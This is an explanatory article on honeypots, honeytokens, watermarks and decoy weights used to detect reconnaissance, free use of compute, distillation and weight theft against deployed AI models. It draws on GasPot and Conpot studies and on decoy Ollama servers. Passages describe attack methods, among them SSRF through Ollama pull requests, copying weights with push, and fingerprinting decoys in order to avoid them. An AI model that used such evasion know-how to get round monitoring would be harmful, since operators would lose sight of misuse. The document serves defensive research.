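# Honeypots and decoys for detecting reconnaissance and model theft against deployed AI systems

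## What a decoy can detect

A honeypot is a computer system that its owner deliberately sets up with no production purpose. Nobody in the organisation needs it for work, so any connection to it is worth examining, unlike a routine connection to the mail server. Spitzner's *Honeypots* (2003) credits the idea to Cliff Stoll's book *The Cuckoo's Egg* and Bill Cheswick's paper *An Evening with Berferd*, which both describe watching an intruder at work.

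Operators of AI systems have adopted the method. They run fake model servers, leave false credentials where a thief will look, build bait into the behaviour of a real model, and put marks in its answers or files that are recognisable in a copy. Which of these is useful depends on how an attacker gets access to the model.

### Ways into a deployed model

A deployed language model's weights are the billions of numerical parameters that training adjusts. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, they "represent a model's knowledge". The weights are files, and anyone with those files and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them closed and only let customers send queries. Serving software loads the weights and computes the answers. Requests reach this software through an interface,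 which consists of a network address and a fixed request format. Credentials, usually a secret string called an API key, establish who is making the request and who pays for it.

Operators often leave the credentials out. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine, has no built-in authentication. By default it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but its official Docker image (a ready-made package for installing it) listens on every network connection, and many tutorials tell users to set it up the same way. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the whole IPv4 address space almost daily for a year from February 2025. They found 152,137 addresses that answered as Ollama at some point, 16,059 of them on the last day. About a quarter appeared on a single day, while a tenth turned up on at least 90. (A scan of this kind also counts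 any decoy good enough to answer correctly.)

A stranger who finds such a server can send it several kinds of request, which *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) sorts by function. Some report the software version and the installed models, some generate text, and some create or delete models. "Pull" downloads weights from an outside registry, and "push" uploads them to one. These functions create four different threats, and a decoy that detects one may miss another.

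Reconnaissance means finding out which systems exist, what they run and whether they can be used. A typical example is asking a server for its list of models. Of the requests received by the decoys that Elzer and colleagues ran, 79.36% sought this kind of information. Reconnaissance may come before an attack or lead to nothing.

Unauthorised use of computing power begins when the visitor runs prompts on someone else's hardware or uses someone else's API key. On a local server, the owner loses capacity. Ollama can also forward queries to paid cloud models, which may leave the owner with a large bill.

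An attacker can extract a model without breaking in, by sending queries through the ordinary interface and training a copy, called a surrogate model, on the answers. A single query of this kind may look innocent. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an honest customer could easily reach. The underlying technique, distillation, also has legitimate uses, and developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

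Weight theft means taking the model files themselves, which gives the thief the original rather than an approximation. Stealing a closed model's weights normally requires access to the machines that store them, although an open Ollama server lets anyone use "push" to copy its models elsewhere. Many of the models on such servers are free to download, so the loss is serious mainly when the owner has trained a private model.

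### Three places to put a decoy

The oldest place to put a decoy is beside the real service. A decoy endpoint is a honeypot that imitates the network address where a model answers requests, and its interaction level is how much it imitates. A low-interaction decoy returns fixed replies. A medium-interaction decoy has some state and logic, so a visitor who deletes a model no longer sees it in the list. A high-interaction decoy is a full working system. The defender learns the most from it, but Spitzner warns that an intruder may take it over and use it against others. Decoys at the lower levels carry less of that risk but are easier to recognise as honeypots.

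A honeytoken, also called a canary, applies the same principle to a piece of data. It is a planted item, such as a fake credential or file, that raises an alert when someone uses or opens it. According to Symantec (2003), Augusto Paes de Barros coined the term that year on a mailing list about honeypots. The standard example is a hospital record for a patient called John F. Kennedy. No such patient exists, so no doctor has a reason to open the file, and an employee who does is probably browsing records without a work reason.

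Decoys placed beside the service can reveal reconnaissance and attempts to use computing power, since both involve trying addresses and keys to see what works. A fake server can also record an attempted "push". Decoys miss almost all extraction from the real model. The accounts Anthropic described already had access to Claude, so their operators had no reason to look for another server.

To catch extraction, the defender has to work within the real model's behaviour. A honey-input is an input or topic that the defender makes attractive to someone probing or copying the model and that ordinary users should almost never send. Someone copying the model reaches it while trying to cover everything the model knows. This gives the defender evidence linked to an account while the extraction is still going on, but the query log cannot show whether anyone trained a surrogate on the answers.

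The last position for a decoy is inside what the thief takes. A watermark is a planted, testable behaviour or pattern that identifies a model or a copy of it. It often depends on a trigger, an input pattern that makes the marked model give a chosen response. If a surrogate trained on the model's answers picks up the watermark, the owner can query a suspicious model with the trigger and check for that response. To detect weight theft, the defender can plant decoy weights, a file of model parameters that has no production use and that the defender can recognise if it surfaces elsewhere. Symantec notes that map-makers are said to have drawn non-existent roads for the same purpose.

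A mark found in a copied model is the most direct evidence of theft, but it comes late. The owner must first find the copy and be able to query or inspect it, which may never happen if the thief keeps the model private. The mark also doesn't by itself identify who took the model. If the copy is a surrogate, trained on the original model's answers, the mark may have an innocent explanation, because a developer who trains on web text might pick up marked answers that other people had posted.

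### The arithmetic of false alarms

An operator could do without decoys and simply watch the real traffic for signs of attack. Suppose a monitor sees 1,000,000 queries, of which 100 are hostile. It catches 99% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That sounds like an excellent detector, and it raises 99 true alerts. But 0.1% of 999,900 harmless queries is about 1,000, so the true alerts sit among ten times as many false ones. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that any one alert is real:

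P(hostile | alert) = (0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

Improving the detection rate hardly helps. Catching all 100 hostile queries would raise the share of alarms caused by hostile queries from 9.0% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise it to about 50%. Harmless queries so outnumber hostile ones that this share depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate.

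Axelsson made this argument about ordinary computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The paper assumes a site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. Even if the detector misses nothing, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 makes a third of all alarms false. At 0.1%, the rate in the example above, only about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would react to them at that rate. The evidence for this was indirect, because no one had run the experiment with security staff. It came from studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar workplaces, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

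A decoy has no regular users, so it doesn't need to sort good queries from bad. Every visit raises an alert, and the chance that an alert is real equals the share of visits that are hostile. If a decoy receives 100 hostile visits and 20 stray ones, that chance is 83%. Spitzner gives the example of a defender who reads ten alerts a day instead of 10,000.

Spitzner's further claim, that honeypots capture only bad activity, no longer holds on the open internet, if it ever did. Search engines for connected devices, such as Shodan and Censys, visit every address they can reach. Hammouchi and Lenzini, whose decoy is discussed below, found that recognised scanning services made up a substantial share of the sources that contacted it. Some users also arrive by mistake, for instance by mistyping an address. If 2,000 such visits are added to the 100 hostile ones, the chance that an alert is real falls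 below 5%, which is lower than for the monitor. Elzer and colleagues therefore do not treat general traffic to an internet-facing server as malicious. The interface asks for no password, so a visitor can read the list of models without bypassing any security.

A decoy records only the activity that reaches it, a weakness Spitzner calls its "limited view". The monitor in the example caught 99% of the hostile queries because it processed all of them, but an attacker who goes straight to the real model leaves no trace in a decoy. A lack of alerts from a decoy is therefore poor evidence that there is no hostile activity.

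Honey-inputs fall between the monitor and the separate decoy, because ordinary customers use the same interface. If one harmless query in 100,000 touches the bait topic, a million harmless queries produce ten false alarms. Ten is tolerable if most of the 100 hostile queries also touch the topic, but the bait is useless if only one does. The designer needs a topic that customers rarely ask about but that someone copying the model can hardly avoid, and these requirements may conflict.

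Some designs give up the statistical advantage altogether. *HoneyRoute* (Jin, 2026) describes a system in which a classifier scores every request to the real service and sends those it flags as malicious to a separate honeypot model. The honeypot therefore also receives harmless requests flagged by mistake. On 103 test requests, 61 of them malicious, the classifier caught 91.8% of the malicious ones, and 90.3% of the requests it flagged were malicious. Those figures imply about six false alarms among the 42 harmless requests, or 14%. At that rate, a service where one query in 10,000 is hostile would divert about 140,000 harmless queries in every million.

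Live traffic is probably easier to sort than a test set, so the real figure could be much lower. Legitimate security research is hard to sort either way. The system at first misrouted 30% of it, and 3.3% after retraining. Misrouted customers may not notice much, since the better of Jin's two substitutes agreed with the production model on 92.9% of harmless test requests. But because the honeypot also receives legitimate requests, an analyst cannot read its log as a record of attackers.

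### On the internet and inside the network

A decoy's location matters as much as its design, because the value of an alert depends on who can reach the decoy. In *InferD*, a honeypot that imitates AI services, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) rank the visitors they planned for from the most common and least skilled to the rarest and most capable: scanners that send the same few probes to every address, visitors who catalogue models and software versions, people trying stolen or guessed keys, operators of exploits for particular flaws, and automated agents that carry on a session over many steps. An internet-facing decoy mostly attracts visitors from the top of this list. It can show which tools are in circulation and which models they request, and it occasionally records a request that leaves little doubt about intent, such as an attempt to read the server's password file. It seldom shows that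 anyone has targeted the organisation specifically.

Hammouchi and Lenzini also distinguish services that a scanner finds through an open port from services that require a credential. The two provide different evidence, because anyone may stumble on an open port, but a planted key in a request must have come from where the defender left it.

Outside scanners cannot reach a decoy inside an organisation's network, so a contact means that an intruder has already got in, an employee is looking around, or an internal tool is scanning the network. There will be few alerts, and each deserves attention, but an alert does not prove malice. Symantec gives the example of an employee who tries to copy a false research plan. The employee may be a thief or may be confused, and the defender needs other evidence to tell which.

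A defender can get such evidence by making the decoy hard to reach by accident. Symantec describes a bogus e-mail, left in a finance director's mailbox, that contains a login for a honeypot server. Someone could connect to that server by mistake, but anyone who enters the planted login has almost certainly read the director's mail. If every executive's mailbox holds a different login, the defender also knows which mailbox the intruder opened. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to know how your business is using honeypots*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses the term "breadcrumbs" for lures like this, which lead from a real system towards a decoy.

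Weight theft is the threat that requires the owner of a closed model to place decoys inside its network. The wein files are normally stored there, and whoever takes them has either broken in or works for the owner. A fake server on the public internet will not detect the copying, and Hammouchi and Lenzini acknowledge that their own instrument cannot observe activity confined to a victim's internal network. A fake weight file in the model store might detect the theft if the thief opens it or copies it along with the real files, but an insider who knows which file is real can avoid it.

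The NCSC's planned national trial covers both kinds of placement. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* gives the targets as at least 5,000 decoys on the UK internet, 20,000 low-interaction ones on internal networks, 200,000 in cloud environments and two million honeytokens. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports that the agency's earlier trials had positive results, but also reports a warning that decoys could lead to a false sense of security. This is a particular danger inside a network, where an empty log could mean either that there are no intruders or that the decoy is badly configured.

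## GasPot and Conpot, the industrial precedents

Researchers ran decoys on the open internet years before there were model servers to imitate. Some of the best-documented ones copy industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, power equipment and factory machinery. Like an open Ollama server, many of these systems obey any correctly formatted command from anyone who can reach them, so the defender has to judge a visitor's intent largely from the commands they send.

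### A fake fuel-tank gauge

Automatic gauges at petrol stations report how much fuel an underground tank holds, how warm it is and whether the tank is leaking. Many owners connect the gauge to the internet to read it remotely. In January 2015 an industry consultant and the security firm Rapid7 found more than 5,300 gauges that anyone could reach, as Lemos reported in *Cyber-Attackers Targeting Web-Connected Fuel Tanks, Experiment Finds* (2015). Soon afterwards Kyle Wilhoit and Stephen Hilt, researchers at the security company Trend Micro, found an American gauge on which someone had changed the name "DIESEL" to "WE_ARE_LEGION". The slogan belongs to the hacktivist collective Anonymous, but in Trend Micro's *Tampered US Gas Pumps Point to Anonymous Group* Wilhoit declined to blame such a loosely organised group on that evidence.

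To find out how often people tampered with gauges, Wilhoit and Hilt built a decoy. *The GasPot Experiment* describes it as a single Python script that imitates the Guardian AST, a common Veeder-Root gauge. The script accepts six commands. Five report a tank's inventory, last delivery, leaks, fuel sold during a shift, and current status. The sixth, S602, changes a tank's label. Each command ends in a two-digit tank number, with 00 for all tanks, so "I20100" requests the inventory of every tank. The script replies to anything else with "9999FF1B", the gauge's code for an unrecognized command followed by a checksum.

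When the script starts, it picks volumes and temperatures at random from plausible ranges, so no two GasPots show the same readings. The operator can add the names of local petrol stations and switch between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Wilhoit and Hilt ran ten of these decoys in the first half of 2015, in the United States, Brazil, the United Kingdom, Jordan, Germany, the United Arab Emirates and Russia. They avoided cloud providers because a real petrol station's gauge would not be in a data centre. They let Shodan list some decoys and kept others out of it, hoping the unlisted ones would catch people who searched for gauges with their own tools.

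Wilhoit and Hilt also watched underground forums and the text-sharing site Pastebin, where people posted lists of exposed gauges. Some lists included GasPots, and nobody pointed out that these were fake. They took this as confirmation that the disguise worked, but the evidence is weak because a visitor who recognised a decoy had no reason to announce it.

### What counted as an attack

Wilhoit and Hilt's conference slides, *The Little Pump Gauge That Could* (2015), report 18 attacks: 12 queries, four modifications and two denial-of-service attacks, which try to knock a device offline. Wilhoit and Hilt excluded most of the traffic by not counting port scans, connections in which the visitor sent nothing further, attempts to identify the server's software, or banner grabbing (collecting the text that a service sends to introduce itself). They counted successful commands that could cause a failure,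 targeted malware, denial of service, and mistyped commands after a connection, presumably because typing errors suggest a person at a keyboard.

The rule keeps the thousands of machines that catalogue the internet from inflating the total, but it fits the 12 queries poorly. Reading a fuel level cannot cause a failure, and Shodan automatically sends the most common command, I20100, as do ready-made scripts for Nmap, a popular scanning tool. The decoys received this command 33 times. Wilhoit and Hilt evidently treated some queries as attacks and others as scans, but they did not explain how they told them apart. Excluding the 12 queries reduces the total to six attacks.

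News reports gave different totals. Lemos reported six decoys, more than 200 scans and basic connections, over four dozen attempts to use commands, and four modifications. Tom's Guide's *Mideast Hackers May Be Attacking US Gas Stations* reported ten decoys and 23 valid commands. The figure of six decoys is probably an error, since six could not have covered seven countries. Most of the other differences come from counting different things. A visitor may connect several times before sending a command and send several commands before changing anything. In the original paper, for example, the renaming command appears nine times but only four modifications resulted.

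The most widely repeated finding was that the United States drew 44% of the attacks, or eight of 18. Wilhoit and Hilt ran more decoys there than in any other country. They had ten decoys in seven countries, with at least two in Jordan, so there must have been three in the United States, two in Jordan and one in each of the others. The American decoys therefore received an average of 2.7 attacks each, compared with two each for those in Brazil, the United Kingdom and the Emirates. One more attack on the British decoy would have given the United Kingdom the highest rate per decoy.

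### Signatures that anyone could forge

Two of the modifications carried a signature. On one decoy in Jordan, someone renamed the first tank "H4CK3D by IDC-TEAM", a phrase that the Iranian Dark Coders Team, a pro-Iranian hacking group, usually leaves on websites it defaces. On the other Jordanian decoy, someone renamed a tank "AHAAD WAS HERE", after an alias that appears in some of the group's defacements. Wilhoit and Hilt thought the same person or group had made both changes, but said it might be someone trying to frame the Iranians. The phrases were public, and anyone could have typed them into an unprotected gauge.

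Wilhoit and Hilt had similar doubts about one of the denial-of-service attacks. For two days, somebody flooded a decoy near Washington, D.C. with traffic that peaked at about two gigabits per second. The requests contained the text "SEAcannnGO", which suggested the Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported Bashar al-Assad. But Wilhoit and Hilt had not seen the group use this technique before, and they noted in their slides that the group, known for publicity, had not publicly claimed responsibility. The source addresses could not establish who was responsible, because an attacker can route traffic through a proxy in another country.

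So the evidence for intent was much better than the evidence for identity, whereas a port scan is evidence of neither. Someone who relabels a fuel tank has interfered with what looks like working equipment, whether as a prank or as sabotage, and a wrong label could lead a delivery driver to put petrol into a diesel tank. The log shows this interference even when nobody knows who did it.

### Conpot and the names nobody changed

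GasPot imitates one device, while Conpot, an open-source honeypot that volunteers still maintain, can imitate many. The project's page, mushorg's *Conpot*, gives its goal as collecting intelligence about the motives and methods of people who target industrial systems. Conpot includes a module for the same Guardian AST fuel gauge that GasPot imitates. Rist (2015), in *Gas Tank Monitoring System Honeypot*, discussed the GasPot research on behalf of the Conpot team a month after the conference talk.

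Conpot uses templates, configuration files that specify which device to imitate and how to reply. According to Conpot's *Customization* guide, the default template imitates a Siemens S7-200 programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and controls machinery. It covers four protocols: Modbus, a simple and very common industrial protocol; S7comm, which Siemens controllers use; HTTP, for a web page; and SNMP, for managing network devices. Community Honey Network's *Conpot Honeypot* lists other templates, including ones for the fuel gauge, an electricity-grid protocol and a Kamstrup utility meter.

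The default template also contains jokes. It names the controller "Technodrome", after the villains' fortress in the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles cartoons, and the plant "Mouser Factory". According to nicoleman0's *Customizing Conpot for Realistic ICS Emulation*, it gives the location as "Venus". The serial number is always 88111222. The web page lists its last edit as Tuesday, 19 May 1993, but that date was a Wednesday.

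An operator can replace all of this before going online, but many don't. Anyone who knows the names can then recognise the honeypot without contacting it, by searching Shodan for "Technodrome". Maesschalck, Giotsas and Race (2021), in *World Wide ICS Honeypots*, ran that search and found 319 devices, 241 of which belonged to the University of Maryland. Censys returned 385, and a third search engine, ZoomEye, returned 4,442. The researchers could not explain why ZoomEye found so many more.

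Some operators had changed the defaults but missed a few. One decoy in Poland showed a new name on its web page, while its file-transfer service still used the default name, Technodrome. Changing only some of the defaults may be worse than changing none, because an attacker who notices the mismatch learns that someone is trying to hide something.

### Conpot beside a real controller

Maesschalck and colleagues at Lancaster University also tested how realistically Conpot responds when a visitor tries to use it. They sent the same requests to a default Conpot and to real Siemens equipment in their laboratory, mainly an S7-300 controller.

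| Test | Default Conpot | Real controller |
|---|---|---|
| Open a connection | Accepted | Accepted |
| Request data | No reply | Data |
| Request processor details | Timed out | Details |
| Upload a block of data | Timed out | Refusal, citing the protection level |
| Nmap's guess at the operating system | Linux, 96% probability | A router, games console, printer or thin client |

The real controller refused the upload, and that refusal was evidence that it was real. Conpot did not respond because nine of the eleven S7comm requests in its configuration were not implemented, including read, write, upload and download. Those requests would show what an attacker wanted to do, so the default decoy could record that someone had connected but little about their methods. The comparison is imperfect because the default template imitates an S7-200, an older and simpler model, but that hardly excuses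 the missing read and write functions.

Nmap's operating-system test exposed Conpot by correctly identifying its host as an ordinary Linux machine. For the real controller, Nmap returned a mix of wrong guesses because it had few fingerprints for industrial controllers.

The Lancaster team then tested whether better disguise would bring more visitors. They ran a default Conpot beside a second one with the telltale names and the file-transfer services removed, first for 54 days and then for another 47. In the first run, the disguised decoy received 367 connections and the default one 257. In the second, the disguised decoy received 491 and the default one 632, but 163 of the default decoy's connections went to the file-transfer services that the disguised one lacked. On the protocols they had in common, the disguised decoy received slightly more connections. Among the addresses that contacted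 only one decoy, more returned to the disguised one.

The data support a weaker conclusion than Maesschalck and colleagues' claim that the changes were a significant improvement. About a quarter of the addresses in the first run belonged to Censys and another quarter to the cloud provider DigitalOcean, and every address probed only one protocol, which is typical of automated scanning. A scanner that visits everything will also visit an unconvincing decoy, so connection counts cannot show whether the disguise would have fooled a person who examined it.

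Changing the names also doesn't alter other behaviour that can identify a GasPot. In *A Framework For Fingerprinting ICS Honeypots*, Zamiri identified GasPots by requesting the inventory twice, less than two hours apart. At a working petrol station, the levels change as customers buy fuel. GasPot sets its readings once, at start-up, and one that Zamiri watched showed the same fuel height, water level and temperature after 13 hours. Zamiri also sent I30100, a command that GasPot doesn't support, and checked for the stock error reply.

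Neither the unsupported command nor a search for default settings was reliable alone. Zamiri lists four gauges that proved to be real, though each looked like a decoy on exactly one of the two tests. Combining the tests worked better. Of 4,838 apparent gauges across the internet, the combination marked 102 as suspicious and 17 as GasPots. In *Time-to-Lie*, Williams, Edwards and Gardiner (2024) identified industrial honeypots from lower-level traffic, the ICMP messages used by the "ping" tool, which editing a template does not change.

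### How many industrial devices are decoys

Once these giveaways were public, researchers could search the whole internet for them. In *Gotta Catch ’em All*, Srinivasa, Pedersen and Vasilomanolakis (2023) scanned 2.9 billion addresses three times over six months, looking for nine popular honeypot programs. They tested each candidate in stages, checking its banner, its web page, how it negotiated a connection and how it replied to particular commands. They found 21,855 honeypots, counting only candidates that failed every test that applied.

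The scan found 965 GasPots and 884 Conpots, together under a tenth of all the honeypots it identified. The rest imitated ordinary web, file-transfer and remote-login servers. 925 of the GasPots and 777 of the Conpots still had their default configuration. Only a quarter of the Conpots ran the latest version, although the developers had released fixes for some known signs that reveal it as a honeypot.

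The scan shows that an attacker could unmask many decoys with a short script, but not that nine out of ten industrial decoys are badly configured. Srinivasa and colleagues searched for default banners and stock replies, so they would have mistaken a carefully disguised decoy for a real system and left it out of the count. They also excluded high-interaction honeypots.

More recently, Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025) estimated in *All that Glitters is not Gold* that up to a quarter of the industrial systems visible on the internet are decoys. They used Censys data on every address that completed a proper exchange in one of 17 industrial protocols. They classed 15% of the roughly 140,000 such addresses in April 2024 as honeypots, and 25% of the roughly 150,000 in January 2025. The 25% figure became widely known through SecurityWeek's *Up to 25% of Internet-Exposed ICS Are Honeypots*.

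These percentages combine evidence of very different strength. Mladenov and colleagues had high confidence in a decoy when its replies matched a known signature, such as Conpot's serial number or a badly formatted date in the fuel-gauge reply. They had medium confidence if the address belonged to a hosting company or had more than 30 open ports, since a controller normally offers only a few services. A single weaker sign, such as a university network or more than ten open ports, gave low confidence. (Two weaker signs together counted as medium.)

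In April 2024 the high, medium and low levels contained 1,713, 11,878 and 6,751 addresses, respectively. Counting only the signature matches would classify 1.2% of the devices as decoys, and adding the medium level raises this to just under 10%. About two-thirds of the suspects were at the medium or high level throughout the study, so excluding the low level would reduce the headline figure from 25% to roughly 17%.

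Mladenov and colleagues checked the weaker signs, network type and open ports, against the fuel-gauge decoys they had already identified by signature. These signs would have caught 99.8% of them, so the method rarely misses decoys of the familiar kind. The check does not measure how often the method mistakes a real device for a decoy, and there was little direct evidence on that beyond a few replies from network owners. The method will also count a decoy as a real device if a power company places it on its own network with one open port and no known signature.

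Emily Austin of Censys told SecurityWeek that the company usually sees lower numbers, possibly because it does not use network type as a sign, but she called the approach reasonable. John Matherly of Shodan said that Shodan now automatically removes industrial honeypots from its search results. This matters more to a decoy's owner than the exact percentage, because attackers who look for targets on Shodan no longer have to spot names like "Technodrome" themselves to avoid the decoys Shodan recognises.

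Of 7,565 apparent fuel gauges, 2,156 (28%) were suspected decoys, a higher share than average. Of these, 1,485 also answered in a protocol for controlling power grids, which petrol stations don't need. GasPot doesn't support that protocol, yet all 1,485 matched its fingerprint, so Mladenov and colleagues think these decoys run a larger package that includes GasPot. Each part of the package is more or less convincing alone, but combining them makes the decoy implausible.

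### How often a public decoy meets a skilled attacker

Better disguise is worth the trouble only if skilled attackers visit public decoys. *Using Global Honeypot Networks to Detect Targeted ICS Attacks* (Dodson, Vingaard and Beresford, 2020) provides the best available test of whether they do. It analyses 13 months of traffic, from March 2018 to April 2019, to 120 decoys in 22 countries run by the Danish company SecuriOT. Up to 15 real industrial devices served all 120 addresses. Each of these high-interaction decoys passed its visitors' commands to a real device and recorded the exchange, so the tests that exposed Conpot at Lancaster would have received genuine replies.

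The decoys recorded about 200,000 packets, which Dodson and colleagues grouped into roughly 80,000 interactions, each a single scan or attack. Nine of these interactions (about one in 9,000), totaling 20 packets, used an industrial protocol with clear malicious intent. Much of the rest came from known research scanners, which accounted for 85% of the traffic in one building-automation protocol and 70% in Modbus.

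Nine attacks in 13 months across the whole decoy network means that a single decoy would be attacked about once every 14 years on average. The true rate may be lower, because four of the nine attacks came from one Vietnamese network within two days in August 2018. If one attacker was responsible for all four, there were only six separate episodes, and the average falls to one in almost 22 years.

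The few attacks were of high quality. Eight aimed to stop a device from working properly, and the ninth replayed recorded commands to a controller whose manufacturer claimed it was protected against this. Four used previously undocumented weaknesses. Dodson and colleagues contrast these results with earlier studies that used Conpot, none of which had found a new or targeted attack. This suggests that the more realistic replies helped, but the earlier studies were also smaller or shorter, which may explain some or all of the difference. The researchers recommend running high-interaction decoys continuously for long periods, in many countries and at addresses where such devices might plausibly be.

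Whether the nine attacks were "targeted" depends on the definition. Dodson and colleagues use the word for attackers who want to harm a particular organisation and know which of its devices to hit. These attackers plainly knew their devices, since they sent commands that would disrupt particular models, but there was no organisation behind the decoys to harm. The Vietnamese, Ukrainian and Seychellois sources had also been scanning regularly throughout the study, which looks more like a search for any suitable device. Outsiders cannot examine the attacks in detail because SecuriOT had agreed with the manufacturers to keep the weaknesses confidential.

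Dodson and colleagues explain why attackers with a specific target stay away from honeypots on the open internet. An attacker who knows the intended device goes straight to it, and one who knows only the victim searches the victim's network. Only an attacker who will take any vulnerable device has much reason to try a stranger's address.

Honeypot avoidance alone does not explain the scarcity. In a separate study of more than 10,000 real industrial devices on the internet, *When will my PLC support Mirai*, Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020) found that the attacks researchers had predicted for nearly a decade had yet to arrive. Trend Micro went further than GasPot in 2019 by building an entire fake factory. It mostly attracted ransomware, fraud and unauthorized cryptocurrency mining, with a few incidents that looked more deliberate, according to Dark Reading's *Elaborate Honeypot 'Factory'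 Network Hit with Ransomware, RAT, and Cryptojacking* (2020).

GasPot recorded 18 attacks on ten decoys in half a year, but only the four modifications would count by the standard of the SecuriOT study, an average of one per decoy every 15 months. The 12 queries would count as reconnaissance, and the flood of web traffic would not count as use of an industrial protocol. Renaming a tank takes one documented command, whereas the attacks on SecuriOT's decoys required detailed knowledge of a controller, and a public decoy will more often record damage that is easy to do.

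The share of hostile traffic that a decoy records depends partly on what it lets visitors do. In the same study, SecuriOT's decoys offered industrial protocols and also had an open port that the Mirai family of malware uses to infect a certain type of home router. They received 7,403 interactions on that port, of which 222 were malicious. All 222 fell on just 15 days, because the decoys posed as vulnerable routers only for short periods in April and July 2018. On other days, machines that were probably infected with Mirai connected, found nothing to exploit and left, so their visits were logged as ordinary scans.

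### What carries over to AI decoys

The GasPot totals varied with the definition of an attack, and so will totals from a fake model server unless its operator records commands separately from scans. Asking Ollama for its version or its list of models is equivalent to I20100, because a search engine may do it to every server it finds. Deleting a model is equivalent to renaming a tank. A request to generate text falls between the two, since a scanner may send one short prompt to check that the server works, while another visitor may send hundreds to get free computing power. A published count should list each type of request separately and give the number of sources, so that readers don't mistake one busy visitor for many attackers.

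Default settings can give away an AI decoy, as they did with Conpot. If a popular package ships with a fixed list of models, the same file dates and one stock reply, a single search will find every copy of it. The operator needs to change all of these and keep them consistent with each other, which the Polish Conpot's operator failed to do. For example, a server that offers a very large model but reports the hardware of a small computer is as implausible as a petrol station that controls the power grid.

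The Lancaster comparison is also easier to repeat for AI, because anyone can install Ollama for free, whereas an S7-300 is specialised equipment. The operator can send identical requests to the real program and the decoy, including malformed and forbidden ones, and compare the error messages as well as the successful replies. Data-centre hosting, which exposed so many industrial decoys, is a much weaker clue here because it is normal to run a model on a rented machine in a data centre.

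Imitating the answers is much harder. GasPot could cover a useful part of a gauge's behaviour with six commands, and its replies were short tables of numbers. A language model accepts any text, so no stock of prepared replies can cover what visitors may ask. A visitor can unmask a decoy that never runs a model, such as InferD, by asking two unrelated questions and getting the same answer. The operator can solve this by putting a real model behind the decoy, as SecuriOT did with real controllers, but every answer then uses computing power, and the visitor may get the free service they came for. The disguise also becomes harder to test. A controller should give the same reply to the same request, apart from readings that change, but a real model may word its answer differently each time, so the operator has to compare the quality, style and speed of many answers.

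## Fake Ollama servers on the open internet

Thousands of real Ollama servers are open to strangers, so a decoy attracts little suspicion. Several groups ran decoy Ollama servers between late 2025 and September 2026. They recorded similar traffic but disagreed about how much of it was hostile.

### What a stranger can ask an Ollama server

Ollama normally listens on port 11434, and each of its functions has its own path, called an endpoint. Some endpoints only give information: /api/version returns the software version, /api/tags lists the installed models, /api/ps lists the models in memory, and /api/show gives the details of one model. The /v1/models endpoint returns the list of models in OpenAI's format, so that software written for OpenAI's service also works with Ollama.

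Other endpoints (pull, push, create, copy and delete) change what is on the server. Pull moves weights in and push moves them out. A visitor can use create to make a variant of an installed model with new standing instructions and give it any name, including that of a well-known model.

The remaining endpoints run a model. /api/generate answers a single prompt, /api/chat continues a conversation, and /api/embed converts text into numbers that represent its meaning. According to Ollama's *API* reference, the server returns each finished answer with its number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and the time the model took to generate them. In one example, the model generated 259 tokens in 4.23 seconds, or about 61 a second. A stranger can therefore estimate the machine's speed from a single prompt.

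### GreyNoise's two campaigns

GreyNoise, a security company that runs sensors across the internet, recorded 91,403 sessions on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026 and identified two campaigns.

In one, visitors tried to make the decoys contact other machines. The model name in a pull request can include the address of the registry to download from, and a vulnerable server will contact whatever address it receives. This attack, called server-side request forgery (SSRF), can let an outsider reach machines behind the victim's firewall. To check whether the attack worked, the visitors supplied addresses at a callback service, which logs every machine that contacts it. The requests came from 62 IP addresses in 27 countries and peaked at 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas.

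The other campaign began on 28 December. In eleven days, two IP addresses produced 80,469 sessions, 88% of the total, and tried at least 73 models by name, including commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude, whose weights are not available to download and run in Ollama. GreyNoise concluded that the visitor was looking for misconfigured proxies, servers that pass requests on to a paid service using their owner's key.

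The prompts were harmless. "Hi" appeared 32,716 times and "How many states are there in the United States?" 27,778 times. A longer version that also asked for the date and the model's identity appeared 17,979 times. Another 8,073 prompts were empty, and 2,024 asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". These counts add up to more than the number of sessions, so either some sessions contained several prompts or other visitors also sent these prompts.

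GreyNoise's Bob Rudis told IT Brew that early language models had particular trouble with the question about states. The answer therefore shows that a model is running and, to some extent, which one. An empty prompt makes Ollama load the model into memory, which confirms that the model is available without leaving a question in the log.

### Reading intent from a scan

GreyNoise thought security researchers or bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, were probably behind the callback campaign. Callback services are a standard research tool, but the campaign's scale and Christmas timing suggested to GreyNoise that this was grey-hat work, which means testing other people's systems without permission but without a clearly criminal aim.

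The technical evidence is mostly about the tool the attackers used. In 99% of the attacks, the web requests had the same fingerprint, which depends on how a program composes them. GreyNoise attributed this to shared software, probably the free vulnerability scanner Nuclei. Sixty-two unrelated people running the same version of Nuclei could leave the same fingerprint, so it does not show that one group was responsible. The Christmas peak is also ambiguous, because an intruder may prefer a week when security staff are away, but amateur researchers also have more free time then.

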